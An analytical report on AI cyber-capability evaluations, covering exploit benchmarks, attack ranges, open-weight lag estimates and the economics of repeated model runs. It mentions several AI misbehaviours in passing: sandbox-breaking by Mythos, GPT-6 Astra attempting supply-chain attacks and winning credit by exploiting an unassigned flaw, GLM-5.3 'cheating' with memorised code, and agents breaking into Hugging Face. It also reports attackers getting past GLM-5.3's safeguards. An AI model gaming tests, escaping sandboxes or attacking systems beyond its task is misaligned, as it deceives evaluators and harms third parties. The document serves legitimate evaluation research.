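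Anthropic offers its newest model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5.2 has fewer restrictions on security work and organisations must apply to use it (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and the company's Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 therefore missed about 190 flaws and Opus 5.5 about 342. Some of the successes may come from memory, since the flaws were already public.

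These results don't rank the companies, because none of them compares GPT-6.2 Astra, Mythos 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 with one another. AISI's December test of the Astra models and Irregular's report compare OpenAI's models with each other, and Anthropic's test compares two of its own. Anthropic does cite an unnamed security firm that tried several companies' models. One in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. This can't show which model is better without the share of the other models' bugs that Mythos missed. The clearest comparison between companies is from spring 2026, when AISI ran the same tests on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

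### AISI's graded tasks

AISI's older tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Grading therefore needs no human judgement, unlike grading the explanations in Fort's and Semgrep's tests. The tasks have four difficulty levels, for technical non-experts, apprentices, practitioners and experts. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two lower levels and 50 million on the two upper ones. Its recent scores are averages over five attempts.

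No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI then tested GPT-5.5 and published a new comparison, which gentic.news summarises. On the expert tasks in a suite of 95, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 48.6%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview was within the margin of error, and smaller than the difference between AISI's two published figures for Mythos Preview (73% and 68.6%).

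All four percentages would fit 105 attempts, for example five at each of 21 tasks. If so, GPT-5.5 had three more successful attempts than Mythos Preview. Repeated attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at different tasks, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will tend to fail every time. The lead of 16 to 19 points over GPT-5.4 is large enough that it is probably real, but it is less certain than it would be if the models had tried 105 different tasks once each.

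### The two ranges of spring 2026

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, whereas in a real intrusion an attacker has to move from machine to machine, using what they learned on the last one. AISI's ranges test this. In each range, experts have chained the network's weaknesses together, and the agent already has access when it starts. The first range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The second, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

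Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so this failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. AISI first reported 2 completions in 10 attempts and later gave the figure as 3. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. By then, AISI had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and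 Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty, so the table gives the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with each result (95% Wilson intervals).

| Model and range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones (first report) | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Later Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
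| Later Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The first two intervals overlap almost entirely, so the results on the ranges gave no reason to put either company ahead. Even the doubling from 3 to 6 completions is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally good, their nine successes would split at least that unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

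Completion rates also exaggerate differences in skill, because one impassable step ends the attack. If an agent has the same chance of getting past each of the 32 steps, it needs a 96.3% chance per step to finish 30% of its runs and a 98.4% chance to finish 60%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the completion rate. That rate still matters most to an attacker who needs the whole chain to work, but it's a poor measure of how much a model has learned. The average number of steps completed is a steadier measure, and it put Mythos Preview clearly but not overwhelmingly ahead of Opus 4.6.

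### Reproducing a flaw and exploiting it

Other tests start with a known vulnerability. In CyberGym, an agent must produce an input that triggers it. ExploitGym, which came out of the same research effort, requires a working exploit. Four institutions built ExploitGym, including the University of California, Berkeley, and Arizona State University. Anthropic says that security researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed, so the companies under test helped make it. ExploitBench also tests exploit-writing, but only against V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser.

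| Test | What the agent receives | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A known flaw to reproduce | Triggering the flaw |
| ExploitBench | 41 known V8 flaws, with their fixes and debugging tools | Each of 16 stages on the way to full control |
| ExploitGym | Several hundred known flaws, each with an input that triggers it | Running unauthorised code on the target through the intended flaw |

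OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, explains the scoring of the two exploit tests. In ExploitBench, a model makes five attempts at each flaw, and the score counts every stage that any of the attempts reached. If the five attempts together reach 8 of the 16 stages, the model gets 50% for that flaw. If a single attempt gains the ability to run any code, the model gets 100%, regardless of the other four. A model can therefore score highly even if most of its attempts fall short of full success. For example, a model with a 40% chance of full success on each attempt would get full marks on about 92% of the flaws.

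GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI warns that the model's knowledge of old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was assigned, but received full credit for exploiting a different known flaw that it recalled in the same software. This shows real skill in exploiting a flaw the model already knew about.

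To reduce the effect of memorization, OpenAI built a private version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's training data ends. GPT-6 Astra still gained full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. These results are better evidence of a gap between the models than the perfect score, although they come from the company that sells both.

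ExploitGym is stricter than ExploitBench. It gives no partial credit, and a second model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw, so the substitution that received full marks on ExploitBench would have scored zero. Scores are much lower. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the original 898 flaws, or 17%, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. OpenAI used an updated version with 869 flaws that keeps the agent offline throughout, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. But the update removed some possible shortcuts, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

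### Small gaps on one task and large gaps on the next

How far apart the models seem depends largely on the test. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, the restricted model Mythos 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 all scored about 84% on CyberGym, within a point of each other. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78% and GLM-5.3 scored 54%. That 24-point gap is equivalent to full marks on about ten of the test's 41 flaws.

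Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Anthropic did not train Opus 5, a general-purpose model, specifically for security work. In the model's safety report, Anthropic found that it had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in Anthropic's later report.

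The widest gap came from a test on Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the browser's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla later fixed. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn them into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment and got part of the way 29 more times. The gap was much smaller on AISI's range, where Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Both comparisons can be right because the Firefox test isolates the skill that improved most, while an attack on a badly defended network also requires many things that Opus 4.6 could already do.

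Repairing software may have improved less. Endor Labs, which sells tools for securing code, tested Fable 5.2 on programming tasks that require secure code. In its *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, the model's code worked in 64.8% of the tasks but passed the security checks in only 36.9%, the same level as Fable 5.1. Endor Labs had removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the real fix from its training data. The new model was 72% cheaper to run. So a new model can be much better than its predecessor at finding flaws without being any better at writing code that avoids them.

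### When a test becomes too easy

A test stops separating models once they all score near the top, which researchers call saturation. Cybersecurity tests saturate quickly. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. OpenAI has retired both tests it previously used to decide whether a model had reached its "High" level of cyber capability, because its models had saturated them. One of the replacements was nearly saturated on its first use. In that test, agents must work out what a program does without its source code, and the programs are private, so models cannot have memorised them. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

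On newer tests that leave room for higher scores, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The two models had seemed nearly tied before, which gentic.news took as a sign that current model designs had reached a ceiling. Epoch AI has a better explanation: both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests people first used to compare them. Epoch AI adds that some people had been discussing an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so the disagreement was partly about different models.

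Faulty grading can also keep the highest achievable score on a test well below 100%. OpenAI found that the public grader for a benchmark of 183 browser flaws could not reliably identify which flaw an agent had triggered, so it marked some correct answers wrong. OpenAI added an agent to audit the results and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer. A similar limit could explain why three very different models all stop at 84% on CyberGym, but the remaining flaws could also be much harder to reproduce, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which.

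### Token limits, safeguards and missing defenders

The results also depend on how many tokens the tester allows. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, forty times the 2.5 million it allows when it compares models over several years. The lower limit keeps old and new results comparable, but it understates the gap between generations because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

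Different test budgets may explain why two testers reached apparently conflicting results on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its usual protections in place. OpenAI's own experts reported that the model had broken into both a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel, using flaws it had discovered itself. They gave it the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without offering ideas. The model took 29 hours to break a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to adapt the exploit to the official release. The two testers may also have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI had an interest in showing off its model, but the finding also contributed to a "Critical" rating that obliged the company to add safeguards.

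Testers usually switch a model's safeguards off. AISI did so for Zero Energy, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without the protections its customers face. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, since a refusal would otherwise count as a lack of skill. The results apply to the developer's own staff, some approved customers, and anyone who steals the model or gets round its safeguards. An ordinary user gets much less help. Pogorelec reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a security request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a test of Fable 5.2 as Anthropic sells it would partly measure Opus 4.8.

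The spring ranges were also easier than most real networks because they had no security staff or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Irregular's results suggest that the lack of defenders matters. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while success at evading detection barely moved. Poor evasion doesn't hold an agent back on a range without defenders. GPT-6 Astra did get through Zero Energy's stronger controls, which partly addresses this concern. But defenders who notice an intruder and shut off the affected machines would be a harder obstacle than fixed controls.

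### Jump or trend

Whether April 2026 was a jump depends on how fast models were already improving. To measure this, AISI estimates how long each of its narrower tasks would take a human expert, then calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to every 4.7 months. The time horizon grows about 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second, so progress had sped up before Mythos Preview was publicly known.

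Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond both trends. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would take about 23 months to get from 16-minute tasks to 8-hour tasks. Mythos Preview appeared a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded in every attempt at AISI's six tasks longer than 8 hours. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at these tasks when it came out, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

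The size of that leap is hard to measure. AISI has timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Its longest task takes 12 hours, too short to show where Mythos Preview would start to fail. The earlier trend is better supported. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general software work, imply 4.2 months.

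Epoch AI found a jump in exploit-writing using an index that combines about 15 cyber tests, most of which measure that skill. According to reading notes on its article at jc-aiwiki, Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 is 2 to 3 months ahead. Even the low end of that interval is a clear departure from the trend, but the index provides little evidence about models' ability to find flaws, because few tests measure that separately.

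A comparable jump had occurred the year before. Irregular keeps a private set of single-skill tasks in three tiers of difficulty. The hard tier requires expert work, such as combining several vulnerabilities or taking apart an undocumented protocol. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the leading models scored near zero on this tier until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. Each score is an average across the best models available at the time. The harnesses also improved over this period, so the rise was not due to the models alone.

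Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploit-writing in April 2026, worth roughly half a year of progress at the earlier pace, but it was one of several large jumps in a period when progress was already speeding up. In September, GPT-6 Astra more than doubled Mythos Preview's success rate on ExploitGym, though on a different version of the test, and solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's real-world challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Mythos Preview had been an isolated jump, 7 months ahead of an unchanged trend, new models should have added little until the trend caught up with it around November 2026.

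## How soon open-weight models catch up

In April 2026, most attackers could not use Mythos Preview to write exploits because Anthropic restricted access to the model. That protection lasts only until someone releases an open-weight model that is equally good at writing exploits, since its developer cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it. Several groups have estimated how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, whose parameters stay with the developer. Their estimates range from about four months to more than a year, mainly because the groups measured different things.

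### Matching scores and subtracting dates

Evaluators usually measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the earliest closed model with about the same score on a set of tests and subtracting the release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 of AISI's short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. The scores were similar at all four difficulty levels, though only eight tasks were at expert level. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

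The lag was longer on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months, since it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model even at its release. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few, and because a model may stall from poor planning over a long task rather than a lack of security skill. Either weakness would still stop an attacker who needs the model to complete the whole chain.

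The lag shortened, but by a rough calculation open-weight models were no closer in ability to the best closed models. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the best models' time horizon also fell, from 8 months to 4.7. At the slower rate, a lag of 6 to 10 months means the best closed model handles tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best open-weight model can. At the faster rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

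The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a more elaborate method that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. This puts models that took partly different tests on one scale. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance, a model 400 points above it should succeed about 91% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. GLM-5.2 was still far behind the newest closed models, scoring 21% on ExploitBench compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

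### Why the estimates disagree

Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. CAISI placed it about four months behind the US frontier, according to Lbath and colleagues. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI found a longer lag for the same model using its index of cyber tests. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate the length of task that models can complete, much as AISI does. It found that open models trailed by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lbath and colleagues fitted parallel trend lines for open-weight and closed models across twelve security benchmarks, and the open-weight line ran about 8 months behind.

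| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber scale | 4 months |
| CAISI, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, reported by Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Several | Length of task completed | 5.7 months |
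| Lbath and colleagues | The best at each date | Twelve benchmarks | 8 months (5.4 to 10.0) |

Whether open-weight models are further behind in security than in other work depends on the tests used. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general AI ability since January 2026, which is shorter than the lag it found in security. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, while its cyber ability was only four months behind.

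The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done so in April, so the lag by this measure was about three months. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, a model five months older. The best US models averaged 28.5.

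Partial credit can make a model seem closer to the frontier than it is. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the points on ExploitBench but never gained the ability to run its own code, the last stage of an exploit. The strongest closed models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

Mistakes in the harness can distort the results much more. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and got an average of 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 it had measured for GLM-5.2. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work to the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings that control how the harness handles the model's reasoning, and GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that CAISI got about 9.8 for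 GLM-5.3, but CAISI took the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one.

A tester who trusted the first run would have reported that Z.ai's new model was worse than its old one. Errors like this make open-weight models look further behind than they are, and attackers can adjust their harnesses for as long as they like. AISI also says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because AISI made no special effort to get their best performance.

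Memorisation may have the opposite effect and shorten the measured lag. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source code and asking the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation shortens the measured lag only if open-weight models depend on it more.

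There is some evidence that public tests overstate how capable open-weight models are, although it comes from general programming. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on public coding tests. On a private test that could not have been in the training data, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 is the most important case because it is the first open-weight model that evaluators have found comparable to Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. That kind of training does not require access to anyone else's restricted model.

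In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.3 produced a working browser-engine exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%). If the models were equally good, a gap of six or more successes would occur by chance over half the time. The data also fit a true success rate for Mythos Preview anywhere from 3 percentage points below GLM-5.3's to 6 points above it. The test therefore gives no sign of a difference, but it could have missed a moderate one.

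The 410 attempts may be ten tries at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, in which case they provide less evidence about other flaws than attempts at 410 different flaws would.

Anthropic also tested the models on an internal set of targets. GLM-5.3 achieved a full hijack in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. The gap between 4% and 6% is less informative than the fact that only the two newer models succeeded at all, since AISI and CAISI had judged Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 comparable in July.

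Anthropic had reasons to publish this comparison, since Z.ai is a competitor and a dangerous open-weight model supports Anthropic's case for restricting access. But by publishing it, Anthropic also conceded that a rival had equalled its showcase model within months, and CAISI's scores support this. CAISI's best-of-three result for GLM-5.3 is equivalent to about 61% on ExploitBench, slightly above the 57% it had measured for Mythos Preview, though it may not have allowed the same number of tries in both tests.

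Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of Firefox, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

GLM-5.3 was less impressive on long attacks. It completed 3 of the 13 scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It never completed the other ten, so its average success rate was at most 23%. That is below GPT-5.6 Sol's 27% and far below GPT-6 Astra's 59%, although Irregular may have used a different set of scenarios for those models.

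The model that GLM-5.3 caught up with was also no longer the best. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and it scored 24 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. In December, about six months after Mythos 5's release, AISI judged that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to it. This second catch-up took a little longer than the first, but it is only one more case.

### A survey of work on real software

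In their survey, Lbath and colleagues dated the first time anyone documented a given level of performance on real software, rather than on the prepared targets that benchmarks use. They grade autonomy on six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars and defined by how much of the task a person still has to do.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advise a person who performs every action |
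| A2 | Carry out specific steps that a person sets |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, if a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work across many of them for long periods |

A system reaches a level only if most of its results hold up, which Lbath and colleagues call "capable" correctness. For "expert" correctness, the results must hold up as often as a human expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. The highest grade requires expert correctness on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. All these grades measure precision, so a system that reports very little can earn a high grade while missing most flaws.

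The survey also records who could use each system: only its builder, selected partners, anyone who signed up, or anyone, because the model was open-weight. It separately grades the evidence as the builder's own report, a report with details others can check, or independent confirmation.

Agents reached A4 for discovery in June 2025. Bug-bounty programmes judged 72% of 886 reports from XBOW, a commercial agent, to be genuine. Agents reached A4 for patching in October, by which time open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from Google's CodeMender. Unattended discovery and repair therefore predate Mythos Preview by at least six months. Mythos Preview, a restricted model, added to the map in May 2026 by extending expert correctness to heavily audited code. By 7 November, no open-weight model had shown that on real software.

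Open-weight models reached A4 for discovery in April 2026, when Google's Chrome team confirmed flaws found by an agent running Kimi K2.5. That was 9.9 months after XBOW. The delay at expert correctness was 13.7 months, measured from an August 2025 study of Android apps to an October 2026 study. In the later study, 94.5% of the reports from a harness running DeepSeek V4 Pro were correct. The survey contains no direct evidence that an open-weight model has reached A4 for patching, so its figure of 9.5 months for that delay is an inference from benchmarks and related results.

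Much of this depends on single sources. The delay at expert correctness could be as short as 5 months if the Android study were excluded, and only the DeepSeek study shows that open-weight models have reached that level.

The way Lbath and colleagues built the map adds some uncertainty. AI agents searched a collection of 53,057 sources and scored the evidence, a script checked their quotations, and two authors reviewed all 128 dated steps. When the authors first scored 16 of the entries, they agreed with the agents on only 10. After they wrote down their scoring preferences and had the agents rescore everything, they agreed on 15 of 16 top levels. The improvement shows that the agents could follow the authors' rules, but other experts might have chosen different rules.

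Lbath and colleagues treat their delays as upper bounds, because an open-weight model may be capable of the work months before somebody builds a harness for it, reports the flaws and publishes the outcome. This is probably right, and it explains most of the difference between their delays and CAISI's four-month estimate. But developers of closed systems may also have reached a given level of capability well before they published anything, in which case the true delay would be longer than the survey's dates suggest.

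### What a head start is worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have similar ones without safeguards. Fasano and colleagues argue that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders this time, and report that members of Project Glasswing used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

Defenders had a head start of a little under five months, which is enough to find and repair many flaws but too short for many organisations to install the repairs. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai said on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two more weeks. If a defender reported a flaw on the first day and the software's maker took the customary 90 days to fix it, the fix would have come out on 6 July. According to a study that Lbath and colleagues cite, a company may then need over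 half a year to get a fix for a program on users' computers installed on 90% of its machines, so the work could last until January 2027.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot extend the head start by improving the safeguards, because anyone with a copy can remove them. GLM-5.3's safeguards were already weak. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while none of those techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit.

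As a precaution, Z.ai used the two-week delay to have vetted security partners evaluate the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough time to test a model and warn a few partners, but not much more. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as saying he believed no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

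Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objects that developers have released one capable open-weight model after another without a visible wave of serious attacks. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, and is a reason to doubt that lack of access to a model is the main thing holding attackers back. It is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, because its weights had been public for only about three months by early December, and zero-day attacks have on average gone undisclosed for far longer. Private use of a model is also hard to see, since no provider keeps a record of it. Still, 日本時事新聞 reports that attackers have installed and used open-weight models in cloud systems they had taken over.

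Critics of restriction also argue that it targets the wrong model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, points out that organised cybercrime involves many tasks and that no single one is the main bottleneck. A moderately skilled agent that criminals can run in private might therefore help them more than a more capable one they cannot get. If so, defenders get only limited protection from closed models staying ahead of open-weight ones. The lead still helps defenders find flaws first, but attackers need only a model good enough for the systems they target, many of which are badly defended.

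Openness also benefits defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, considers that overstated, because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. They disagree partly because they have different defenders in mind. Unlike most hospitals, Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack.

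A commentary in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on improving the security of public and private systems. Lbath and colleagues advise defenders to assume that attackers already have these abilities. Restriction is still useful because the delay gives defenders a few months to make those improvements. It helps most where the organisation with early access also owns the code and can install the fix itself.

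## Whether many cheap runs can replace a stronger model

Attackers with money may not have to wait for an open-weight model to match the best closed one, because they can run the models they already have many more times. Older models sometimes find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, and each extra run is another chance to find them. A state-level team also has its own harnesses, and experts who can sort the results and finish what a model leaves undone. If all this is enough to match a stronger model's results, a new model would save such a team some money but not make it much more capable.

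In April, Semgrep argued that an open-source model that needs ten runs to find a vulnerability still makes financial sense if it costs a tenth as much. Fort argued that "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere will beat one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. But a stronger model has to be limited to selected code only if running it everywhere is too expensive. Anthropic paid under $20,000 for a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an amount even a small company could afford.

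There is good evidence that existing models sometimes find such flaws. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, tests other models on nine flaws that Mythos had found, all believed to be too recent for the models' training data. Each model received the file containing the flaw, with no hint about what to look for, and had one attempt. GPT-5.5 found four. So did a small open-weight version of Gemma 4, which had a few extra attempts because its server kept crashing. On one of those, it found a hard flaw that only Opus had found until then. The test included only flaws that Opus 4.7 could explain when pointed at them, so the results don't apply to subtler ones.

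Z.ai counted 2,436 vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The security company Forescout tried 50 models on simpler tasks. All of them could do basic vulnerability research and half could build working exploits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. Forescout also found four zero-days in one program, including one in code that its staff had checked by hand.

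### The cost of a run and the cost of a finding

If one run has a chance *p* of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Reaching a 95% chance takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) runs, or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. A weak model with a *p* of 0.01 needs about 298 runs, and a strong one with a *p* of 0.2 needs 14.

AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges costs about $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. If a weak model costs $1.19 a run and a strong one $85, the total cost of runs is much lower with the weak model, at $355 compared with $1,190. But runs also produce false findings that somebody has to check. In this example, dismissing each one takes an expert 12 minutes and costs $20, at $100 an hour. The weak model produces five false findings per run, and the strong model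 produces one every two runs. The values of *p* and the false-finding rates are invented for illustration.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per run | 1% | 20% |
| Runs for a 95% chance | 298 | 14 |
| Cost of the runs | $355 | $1,190 |
| False findings | 1,490 | 7 |
| Cost of checking them | $29,800 | $140 |
| Total | About $30,200 | $1,330 |

More generally, if a run costs *c* and produces *f* false findings that each cost *v* to check, the average cost of finding the flaw is (*c* + *fv*)/*p*. In this example, the strong model is cheaper if checking a false finding costs more than about 56 cents.

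By that threshold, cheap runs do better where software can check the findings, as AddressSanitizer does for memory errors. Removing duplicates also helps, because a mistake the model repeats in every run then needs checking only once. If a harness could merge the weak model's 1,490 false findings into fewer than about 50 distinct ones, the weak model would be cheaper again.

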